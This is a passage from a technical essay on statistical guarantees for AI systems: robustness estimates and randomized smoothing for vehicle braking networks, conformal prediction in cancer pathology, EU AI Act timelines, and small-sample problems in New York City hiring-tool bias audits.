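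Four of the six estimates are also lower than the true failure rate, which is normal for estimates but should rarely happen with upper bounds. The comparison also included networks from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. RoMA estimated their failure rates at between about 1 and 3 percent in under 16 minutes, but the exact method ran out of time on all of them, so the accuracy of those estimates is unknown.

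### Averaging over many images

RoMA's score applies to one image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) scores a whole category, such as pedestrians, by drawing a sample of images from it, discarding those that the network gets wrong, running RoMA on the rest and averaging the scores. The paper tests this method on a network with about 800,000 parameters that sorts small photographs into ten categories. With 100 images per category, the average scores ranged from 99.52 percent for cats and ships to 99.91 percent for airplanes. The airplane images all showed one type of airliner, so that score is weak evidence of how robust the network is on other aircraft.

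gRoMA discards the images that the network gets wrong, so it measures how stable the correct answers are, not how often the network is correct. The network in this experiment was wrong on 6.3 percent of ordinary test images. A braking network that missed one pedestrian in 20 in perfect conditions could still get a perfect gRoMA score if disturbances never changed its correct answers. The certificate would therefore need a separate accuracy test.

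The average failure rate can also be low even if the network fails often on some images. In the original RoMA experiments, the average failure rate for cat images was 2.9 percent, with a standard deviation across images of 8.8 percentage points. The figures would be about the same if nine in ten images never failed and the rest each failed under 30 percent of disturbances. If a braking network's failures are concentrated on pedestrians in dark clothing, a low average does little to protect them. Levy and Katz recommend testing categories separately, but this helps only if the testers have thought of the right categories.

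### Is the result an upper bound?

Levy and Perl promise a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the failure rate, and the bound comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to gRoMA's average. For n independent scores that all lie in a range of width w, the chance that the sample average is too high by more than t is at most

exp(−2nt²/w²)

RoMA's scores are probabilities, so w is 1 unless someone can prove a narrower range. With 100 images and the gRoMA experiment's 5-point tolerance, the formula gives exp(−0.5), or 61 percent, which is too high to give any assurance. The paper instead reports chances below 0.16 percent for every category, because it sets the range at five of the sample's standard deviations either side of the mean.

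Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that holds for every image, including those not drawn, so the observed spread can't be used in its place. Suppose 2 percent of images fail under half of all disturbances and the rest never fail, so the true failure rate is 1 percent. A sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of missing all the fragile images. If it does, the observed spread is zero, and the formula gives a zero probability of error. With the correct range, 100 images give an estimate that is accurate only to within about 12 percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

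Even with a correct range, Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for the random choice of images and treats each image's score as exact. If the fitted curve understates every failure probability by a factor of 100, the average does too, and sampling more images won't reveal the error. Leaving the images for which RoMA returns no result out of the average also assumes that they fail no more often than the rest.

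The number of images required is also infeasible. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99 percent confidence. They don't give the number, which is about 2.3 billion billion images, even if every score is 100 percent. The zero-failure formula requires about 4.6 billion cases for the same claim.

gRoMA's average estimates the chance that a random image fails under a random disturbance. A simpler way to bound that chance is to draw a new image for each trial, disturb it once, and count the failures. The exact binomial bound then applies without a fitted curve. A hundred trials without a failure give an upper limit of 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the tester includes images that the network gets wrong even without a disturbance, the result also covers ordinary errors. This method can't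 establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion either, but its limit is valid for the images and disturbances sampled.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They write that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic region and so certify an unsafe system as safe, which is hard to reconcile with a definitive bound. They also warn that industry has not adopted the tools, that a badly chosen domain would certify compliance with the wrong thing, and that the certificate no longer holds if operating conditions move outside the chosen domain.

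When the scores aren't normally distributed, the paper suggests narrowing the domain until they are and marking the rest as uncertified. This is honest if the certificate prominently lists the exclusions, but it selects disturbances by how well they suit the method, and drivers will still encounter the excluded ones.

### Random disturbance and deliberate attack

RoMA measures a network's robustness to accidental disturbances and excludes deliberate attacks, which can have very different effects on the same network. Suppose a simplified classifier adds up the 3,072 pixel values of a 32-by-32 colour image with equal weights, and its answer depends on whether the total exceeds a threshold. If each value may change by at most ε, an attacker can raise the total by 3,072ε. Independent, uniformly random changes mostly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only √(3,072/3) · ε = 32ε.

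The attacker can therefore move the total 96 times as far as a typical random disturbance. If the threshold is half as far away as the attacker can move the total, a random disturbance would have to be 48 standard deviations from its average to change the answer. This will never happen in practice, so RoMA would give a perfect score to an image that an attacker can easily exploit. Real networks are more complicated, but the same cancellation explains much of the gap.

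It is reasonable to test a braking system against accidental disturbances first, since cars encounter dirt and glare every day but sabotage rarely. But glare or a scratch alters many neighbouring pixels together, unlike noise that changes each pixel independently. These joint changes don't cancel out, so they can shift a network's output much further than independent noise of the same size. A tester would have to simulate such disturbances realistically, as Levy and Perl intend, and also know how often disturbances of each strength occur.

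### A certificate for every disturbance within a radius

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that also holds against attackers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn an existing network into a new classifier that adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. They prove that no disturbance below a certain size can change the answer that is most likely under the noise.

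Suppose the network answers "pedestrian" on a share p of noisy copies, where the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value. An attacker now shifts the image by a distance r, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. The worst network consistent with p is one whose boundary between "pedestrian" and everything else is flat and at right angles to the shift. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve below z standard deviations, that boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. After the shift it is closer by r, and the share of "pedestrian" answers becomes

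Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The answer stays the same as long as this exceeds one half, which it does for every r below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This holds for any network, however large or irregular. RoMA works only if a normal curve fits the network's scores, whereas here the only normal distribution used is that of the noise, which the tester generates.

The tester still has to estimate p by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the network classifies 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as "pedestrian". The Clopper-Pearson lower limit for p at 99.9 percent confidence is about 98.9 percent. Φ⁻¹ of that limit is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 ≈ 0.57.

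The number of samples limits the radius even when all 100,000 copies give the same answer. The lower limit for p is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 99.993 percent, and the radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95. If the network answered "pedestrian" for every possible input, the true radius would be infinite, but 100,000 samples can't establish that. Each tenfold increase in computing adds only about half a σ to the maximum radius, which is about 4.3σ with a million samples and 4.8σ with ten million.

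More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and his co-authors measured both effects on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Noise σ | Correct without a disturbance | Radius | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

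These radii are small. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 brightness steps out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels. Spread evenly over every value in a 224-by-224 colour photograph, a radius of 0.5 allows only a third of one step. Glare would change the image far more than that radius allows. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure, and one obvious reason is that attackers don't have to stay within the radius.

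Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Classifying a photograph without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about two metres in that time. With so few copies, the classifier declined to answer 12 percent of the time. Newer hardware is faster, but the car would still have to run its network many times for each image, because the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

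*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification and much higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it certified 81 percent of images at a radius of 3.0, compared with 29 percent for the best earlier method in its comparison. This radius is measured as the sum of the absolute changes, so it isn't comparable with those in the table. The method approximates the network as linear near each image, which the 2019 theorem does not require.

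With smoothing too, a tester needs a random sample of the road scenes the car will encounter to estimate how often the braking network will be correct and certified. Each certificate covers only one image. The 49 percent in the table comes from 500 test photographs, so it has a sampling error of about 4 points and applies only to photographs like them.

### What European law requires

Levy and Perl wrote their proposal because the law requires AI systems to be safe but doesn't specify how safe. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. This requirement covers resilience to faults in the environment and to deliberate manipulation, so a RoMA certificate would address only part of it. Providers must also test their systems against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, but the Act doesn't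 set the thresholds, so in practice the company selling the system chooses them.

These obligations don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

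Standards could supply the missing numbers. The Act presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, a European standard that the European Commission has accepted for this purpose. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, October 2025) announced measures to have them ready by the end of 2026.

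By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard existed. It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, and deals with the provider's quality management system, so it does not limit how often a model may fail. Standards for accuracy and robustness were still in development. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the accuracy draft as containing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so the draft is unlikely to limit how many pedestrians a braking system may miss.

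The AI Act would not govern the braking system directly. It places motor vehicles in a group of products for which sector-specific law sets the requirements, taking the Act's requirements into account. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes. Levy and Perl present their certificate as evidence for the Act's articles on risk management and robustness, but the authority that sets the limit for a car would have to act under vehicle safety law.

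### Choosing the limit

Levy and Perl are right that an authority outside the company should set the limit before the test. They compare it to a speed limit, which allows some deaths in return for mobility, and they want public deliberation because engineering alone can't settle such a trade-off. A developer who chooses the limit after seeing the results can always pass. The authority also has to specify the disturbances, because a developer who may choose milder glare can meet almost any limit without improving the network.

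Copying the aviation figure of one in a billion per hour skips that deliberation. The figure came from a risk budget for airliners, whereas emergency braking in a car is a backup that matters only when the driver has failed to brake. If, for illustration, drivers failed to brake in an emergency once in 10,000 hours, the hourly limit would allow the system to miss 1 in 100,000 of those emergencies. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 simulated or staged emergencies without a miss, with each type of emergency as common as it is in real driving. Unnecessary braking would need its own limit, because a system that braked constantly would meet the limit on misses.

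## Cancer diagnosis with guaranteed prediction sets

A diagnostic program can hand a difficult case to a doctor, whereas a braking network has to act on every image. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses this option by turning a model's single answer into a set of possible answers. It guarantees the set's coverage, the probability that the set contains the true answer. If the set for a biopsy is {cancer}, the program has made a diagnosis, but if it is {benign, cancer}, a pathologist has to decide.

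Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied conformal prediction to prostate biopsies from a screening trial in Stockholm. They trained neural networks on 6,951 digitised biopsies and used another 837 labelled biopsies for calibration, which sets the threshold for the guarantee. The target was 99.9 percent coverage. The main test used 794 biopsies from 123 other men, with the same laboratory and scanners. A second test used 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, such as rare cancers and benign growths that look like cancer.

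| Test biopsies | Errors of the AI alone | Errors with prediction sets | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794 ordinary | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| 179 unusual | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

On the ordinary biopsies, the sets avoided 13 of the 14 errors but left a pathologist with 175 biopsies to read. Olsson and colleagues compare the remaining error rate of 0.1 percent with a rate of about 2 percent reported for pathologists. The comparison favors the program, because pathologists also have to diagnose the hard cases. The one remaining error was a missed cancer, and one miss among 354 cancers is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.3 percent. That upper limit should probably be higher, since biopsies from the same man resemble each other.

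The guarantee did not hold when the scanner changed. When the team trained the system on images from one make of scanner and tested it on 449 slides digitised with another, it erred more often than the tolerated rate, whatever rate they chose. Errors stayed within the tolerated rate when the same slides were digitised with the training scanner. The system also exceeded the tolerated rate on 330 slides from another Stockholm laboratory and 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway.

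A statistical comparison with the calibration data could detect the mismatch from only 49 slides for the new scanner, and from 10 and 12 for the two outside laboratories. Conformal prediction doesn't perform this check automatically, so a hospital has to do it before relying on the prediction sets. Measuring the actual error rate requires biopsies that a pathologist has already diagnosed.

### From a score to a set of answers

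Split conformal prediction, the usual version, adds four steps to a trained model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes them as follows.

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a patient. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that answer.
2. Run the model on n calibration patients and record each patient's score for the true diagnosis.
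3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient, score every possible answer and keep those that score no higher than the threshold.

With 1,000 calibration patients and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set includes every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15 percent. The set is {cancer} for a patient whose probabilities are 97 percent cancer and 3 percent benign, but it includes both diagnoses when the probabilities are 70 and 30 percent.

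The proof requires only that the calibration patients and the new patient be exchangeable. For simplicity, we assume that no two scores are equal. Every ordering of the n calibration scores and the new patient's score for the true diagnosis is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1.

The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when the new score is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens when at most k−1 calibration scores are lower, or in other words when the new score's rank among all n+1 is at most k. The probability is therefore

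k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α

In the example it is 901/1,001, or 90.01 percent. Ties can only raise it.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. A model that guesses at random has the same coverage as an excellent one, but its sets are long and useless. The guarantee is also useless when the calibration set is so small that k is larger than n, because no calibration score has rank k and the prediction set has to contain every answer. A target of 90 percent requires at least 9 calibration cases, 99 percent requires 99, and 99.9 percent requires 999.

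Olsson and colleagues set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, using 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. By the formula, neither number is large enough for 99.9 percent coverage, so every prediction set should have contained both diagnoses. Their description leaves out the "+1", which in effect puts the threshold at the worst calibration score. The program then rules out cancer only if a biopsy fits that diagnosis worse than all 366 calibration cancers did. By the rank argument, this rule's coverage for cancers is 366/367, or 99.7 percent, which allows nearly three times as many missed cancers as the stated 99.9 percent.

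### Coverage after calibrating once

The 90 percent coverage in the proof is an average over calibration sets as well as patients. A hospital calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of patients, so it needs to know how much coverage at its own threshold might differ from 90 percent.

Replace each score by the share of all patients whose scores are lower. For 1,000 random patients, these shares are 1,000 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage of the finished system is the 901st smallest of them. Statisticians know this quantity's distribution as Beta(901, 100). Its mean is 90.01 percent, and its standard deviation is

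√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,002) ≈ 0.0095

or about one percentage point. Most calibration sets of this size therefore give a coverage between 88 and 92 percent, and nearly half give less than 90. A hospital that wants 95 percent confidence of at least 90 percent coverage can use the 916th score as its threshold instead of the 901st. The price is slightly larger sets.

When the calibration set is small, coverage can fall well below the target. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, calibrated a classifier of colon tissue on many different sets of ten images, with a target coverage of 90 percent. Average coverage was above the target, but 19 percent of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85 percent. This is close to the theoretical figure. With ten cases the threshold is the highest calibration score,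 and the chance that it covers less than 85 percent of patients is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent. Such shortfalls disappeared with 200 images. Kladny and colleagues object to the common claim that conformal guarantees hold for calibration sets of any size. The claim is true, but the guarantee is for coverage averaged over calibration sets, and a hospital would get that average only if it recalibrated with fresh cases for every patient.

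For the prostate study, this calculation reduces to the zero-failure bound. A threshold at the worst score covers all 366 calibration cancers, so with 95 percent confidence it misses at most about 3/366, or 0.8 percent, of similar future cancers.

### What an average guarantee can hide

Suppose that 90 percent of patients have ordinary tissue and get sets with 95 percent coverage, while the rest have tissue that the model handles badly and get only 45 percent. The average is

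0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

so the guarantee holds. Out of 1,000 patients, the sets miss the true diagnosis for 45 of the 900 with ordinary tissue and for 55 of the 100 others. A patient in the smaller group is 11 times as likely to get a set without the right answer, and nothing in the average coverage reveals it.

The unusual biopsies in the prostate study show a milder form of this. Three errors in 179 is 1.7 percent, 17 times the tolerated rate. The program made few errors because it left a large share of cases undecided, but for the same reason it cleared none of the benign look-alikes.

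Coverage can also differ between short and long sets. Olsson and colleagues had the system grade the 354 cancers in the main test on a five-step scale of aggressiveness, with a coverage target of 80 percent. The sets listed several grades, including the right one, for 153 cancers, gave only the right grade for 132, missed it for 62, and were empty for seven. Coverage was thus 81 percent, which met the target. But if most of the 62 misses named a single grade, nearly a third of the system's single-grade answers were wrong. A set with several grades counts as a success if it includes the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes.

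(The "right" grade here is one experienced pathologist's judgement. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded, the system's sets contained 83 percent of the individual votes, so they gave a fair picture of how much specialists disagree.)

Each patient gets their own prediction set, but the 90 percent probability applies across the population. Doctors and patients will naturally read it as a statement about the individual patient. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, complain that applied papers encourage this by calling the sets personalised. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions with about 500 calibration cases, describes the method as giving each individual an uncertainty bound useful for personalised healthcare.

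### Why nobody can guarantee 90 percent for each patient

*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) recounts a 2005 proof by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues that, when inputs vary continuously, only trivial prediction sets can guarantee 90 percent coverage at every individual input without assumptions about the distribution.

To see why, suppose this guarantee holds for every patient and every population. No two biopsies produce exactly the same image, so we can draw a region around the new patient's image that is small enough that all 1,000 calibration images almost certainly fall outside it. Suppose a second population matches the first except in this region, where the true diagnosis is always some rare sarcoma. Calibration data from the two populations look the same, so the method behaves the same way in both. The guarantee also holds for the second population, so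 the new patient's prediction set must include the sarcoma with a probability of at least 90 percent.

The same argument works for any other diagnosis, so the method must include each conceivable diagnosis about 90 percent of the time, even for a patient whose biopsy is obviously benign. One method that meets the guarantee lists all diagnoses for nine patients in ten, chosen at random, and none for the tenth. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman showed in 2014 that, under the same guarantee, prediction intervals for a number such as survival time must have infinite expected length.

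The argument applies only if we assume nothing about how the diagnoses of patients with similar-looking tissue are related. In practice, these diagnoses are usually similar, and a statistician who assumes this in a precise form can do much better. But the guarantee then depends on that assumption, so it is no longer distribution-free.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) looked for achievable guarantees between average coverage over all patients and coverage for each individual patient. One such guarantee is 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, without naming the groups. A crude way to get this is to raise average coverage to 99 percent. Even if all the misses then fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of it. Barber and her colleagues found that no method can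 do substantially better if any group may count, so a developer who wants useful prediction sets has to specify which groups matter.

### The repairs and their prices

If the groups are known, the simplest fix is to calibrate each one separately. The rank argument then applies within each group, and the patients with 45 percent coverage get their own threshold, which raises their coverage to 90 percent. Their prediction sets become larger, because the model hasn't improved. The developer also needs enough calibration cases in every group. Five scanners, four age bands and three regions make 60 combinations, so 1,000 cases for each would require 60,000 biopsies.

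Separate calibration for each diagnosis also works, even though a new patient's diagnosis is unknown. The program compares the score for "cancer" with a threshold set using the calibration biopsies that had cancer, and the score for "benign" with a threshold set using the benign ones. Olsson and colleagues did this. It matters a great deal in screening because otherwise a program could reach 90 percent coverage by covering all the benign biopsies and missing many of the cancers.

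This repair is difficult for rare diseases because it requires many cases. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, tested how often a program that recommends what to do about skin lesions would send a dangerous cancer to routine follow-up. It made no such error in 42 cases of squamous cell carcinoma. For a single test, that result gives an upper limit of 6.9 percent on the error rate. Li and Yu also had to allow for testing many candidate policies at once, which raised the limit to 21.6 percent, so they refused to certify that the rate was below 5 percent. With the same allowance, certification would have required about 200 error-free cases.

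Some cohorts are too small to set aside any cases for calibration. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of advanced lung cancer, instead used jackknife+, which refits the model repeatedly, leaving out one patient each time. The study aimed for 80 percent coverage because a target of 90 or 95 percent would have left many more patients without a definite prediction. The general theorem for jackknife+ guarantees only 1−2α coverage, which is 60 percent here, although actual coverage is usually close to the target.

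A second repair covers a chosen family of shifts in the patient population. In 2023, Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès proposed letting the threshold vary with a patient's features, such as age and scanner type. The developer lists the features, and coverage then holds for every population obtained by reweighting the original one according to them. The groups may overlap, so 60 combinations no longer need 60 separate calibration sets if it is enough to guarantee coverage for each scanner, age band and region as a whole. A longer list can make the prediction sets larger than necessary, because with d adjustable quantities and n calibration cases, average coverage can exceed the target by roughly d/n. The guarantee does not extend to groups and shifts outside the list.

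Reweighting is cheaper if the developer knows how the population will change. Suppose the calibration patients were 10 percent over 70, and a new clinic's patients are 40 percent over 70. If the patients over 70 are the group with 45 percent coverage, the old threshold now gives

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%

To correct this, the developer gives each calibration patient an importance-sampling weight w, the new probability of such a patient divided by the old one. Patients over 70 get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and the others 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The new threshold is the smallest score q for which

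(sum of w over calibration scores ≤ q) ≥ (1−α) · (sum of all calibration weights + w of the new patient)

If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary rank formula. Ryan Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proved in 2019 that reweighting restores the average guarantee in the new population. The older patients may still have lower coverage than the others, so reweighting does not replace calibration by group.

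Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of calibration cases, which is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. For 100 older and 900 younger patients, this is 1,000²/2,000 = 500, half the original number. The more the populations differ, the more the threshold depends on a few heavily weighted patients.

Reweighting would not have fixed the prostate system on a new scanner. It requires that the new cases also occur in the old data, only at a different frequency, and the old data contained no images from the new scanner. It also requires that the same image would get the same diagnosis in both places. In Stavanger, the local pathology department had graded the biopsies, so different grading habits may have caused part of the mismatch there. In both situations, a hospital is better off recalibrating on its own diagnosed biopsies.

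### Do doctors decide better with prediction sets?

A prediction set can be useful because it includes diagnoses that the model's single best answer leaves out. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) classified cancers from several kinds of data, and its sets contained the right label in 79.7 percent of the cases where the single best answer was wrong. For one breast cancer patient, the set contained three subtypes that differed mainly in HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, which suggested a further laboratory test. However, the 79.7 percent is hard to judge without knowing the size of the sets, because sets that always included every label would score 100 percent.

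*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cell images with the labels several experts gave each image. The sets reliably included the true class, but often also included classes the experts considered unlikely.

Hullman and colleagues see a more basic difficulty. A doctor can use a well-calibrated probability to weigh the risks of each action, but a prediction set doesn't show which of its members is more likely. Some people use a set to check a judgement they have already made, and others use it to narrow down the options before judging. The coverage guarantee gives no reason to prefer either use. It also doesn't prevent a doctor from choosing the wrong diagnosis from a set that contains the right one, and treating melanoma as a harmless mole does far more harm than the reverse.

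*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), a preregistered randomised experiment, found that conformal sets made people more accurate, but the tasks weren't clinical. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (2025), Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues had 62 cardiologists read heart traces with either a single AI suggestion or a set of them. Those given sets were more accurate, especially on complex cases and if they had less than ten years of experience. The researchers simulated the AI's advice, so the result shows what sets could do if a real system's advice were as good.

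Prediction sets did not help in a larger experiment on sepsis treatment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomised 228 critical care physicians to receive different kinds of advice on difficult cases.

| Advice shown | Optimal treatment chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
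| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One recommendation | 56.3% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

The difference between one recommendation and several options could be due to chance. The options were the treatments with the lowest predicted mortality, without a coverage guarantee. The advice was often poor, and always following the single recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8 percent of the time. Physicians who saw one weak recommendation often moved to a better treatment close to it. Those who saw several options tended to pick one of them whether or not the advice was good, and a few found the conflicting suggestions frustrating.

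The prostate system depends less on how doctors choose within a set, because there are only two diagnoses and a pathologist reads any biopsy whose set is undecided. The accuracy of those readings still matters. Olsson and colleagues estimated that sharing the work with pathologists would raise the AUC, a measure of how well a system separates cancers from benign tissue, from 99.7 to 99.9 percent, assuming that the pathologists read the flagged biopsies with expert accuracy.

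Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, give a reason to test that assumption. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. They withheld the AI's wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and instead showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Where predictions were withheld, the clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when no AI was involved. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that the message was neutral, but some clinicians may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong. The increase was concentrated among clinicians who had never used such tools, so training might reduce it. If pathologists reacted the same way when the program left a biopsy undecided, they would miss cancers they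 would have found without it, even though the coverage guarantee still held.

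## Auditing a hiring or lending system for unequal treatment

An auditor looking for unequal treatment in a hiring tool has to compare groups of applicants. New York City requires such comparisons under Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or screens candidates and replaces or substantially assists human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

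NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the number at the centre of the audit, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. If a tool only gives scores, auditors instead use the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. They calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two.

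US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

### Ratios from seventeen applicants

In the city's example, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2 percent) and 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2 percent). The women's impact ratio is 0.79, just below four-fifths. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The exact 95 percent interval for 7 of 17 runs from 18 to 67 percent, so even if we treat the men's rate as known, the ratio could range from 0.35 to 1.29.

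The next table shows how often a ratio is misleading in each direction, assuming the group selected most often has a known selection rate of 50 percent.

| Applicants in the smaller group | Equal treatment, but the ratio is below 0.8 | True ratio of 0.7, but the reported ratio is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 49% |
| 20 | 13% | 40% |
| 100 | 2% | 17% |
| 400 | under 0.1% | 2% |

Dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate makes false alarms more common, because chance has usually raised the highest observed rate. With 14 groups of 50 applicants each and a tool that selects every applicant with 50 percent probability, the chance that at least one ratio falls below 0.8 is about 99 percent.

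Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Doing so would remove the 17 women, but a percentage is a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough. The city's second example has only 168 applicants, so a group of four makes up 2.4 percent and must be included. Three of the four scored above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67.

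The rules allow substitute data when there is too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but the department has set no standard for statistical significance.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, including staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but found reports for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

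In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. With so many small groups, some low ratios would appear by chance, and some real gaps would go unnoticed.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the department doesn't allow auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, and s of the n known members of a group were selected, the group's true selection rate lies between

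s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the city's first example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, and another 250 applicants have no recorded race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits could fall below 0.8, compared with 28 percent if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

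Some audits contained no evidence about the tool. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit would show equal treatment for any tool. Other reports pooled data from several employers, so a reader couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that published the report.

New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of a New York State Comptroller review from December 2025, reports that the city department enforcing the law found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The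 department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a larger budget, a new research division and a commissioner whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. More inspections would catch missing and defective audits, but a ratio based on 17 people would still be uninformative.

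### Looking again every month

A yearly audit also fits poorly with how employers use these tools. Applications arrive every day, vendors update the software, and an auditor who suspects a problem in March shouldn't have to wait until December. But repeating a standard significance test each month on the data so far makes a fair tool more likely to fail at least once, because the test is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

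The table gives the probability of at least one false alarm when every test uses the 5 percent level.

| Number of looks | Testing all data so far | Testing only the new data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |

The middle column rises more slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it also approaches 100 percent if the auditor never stops testing.

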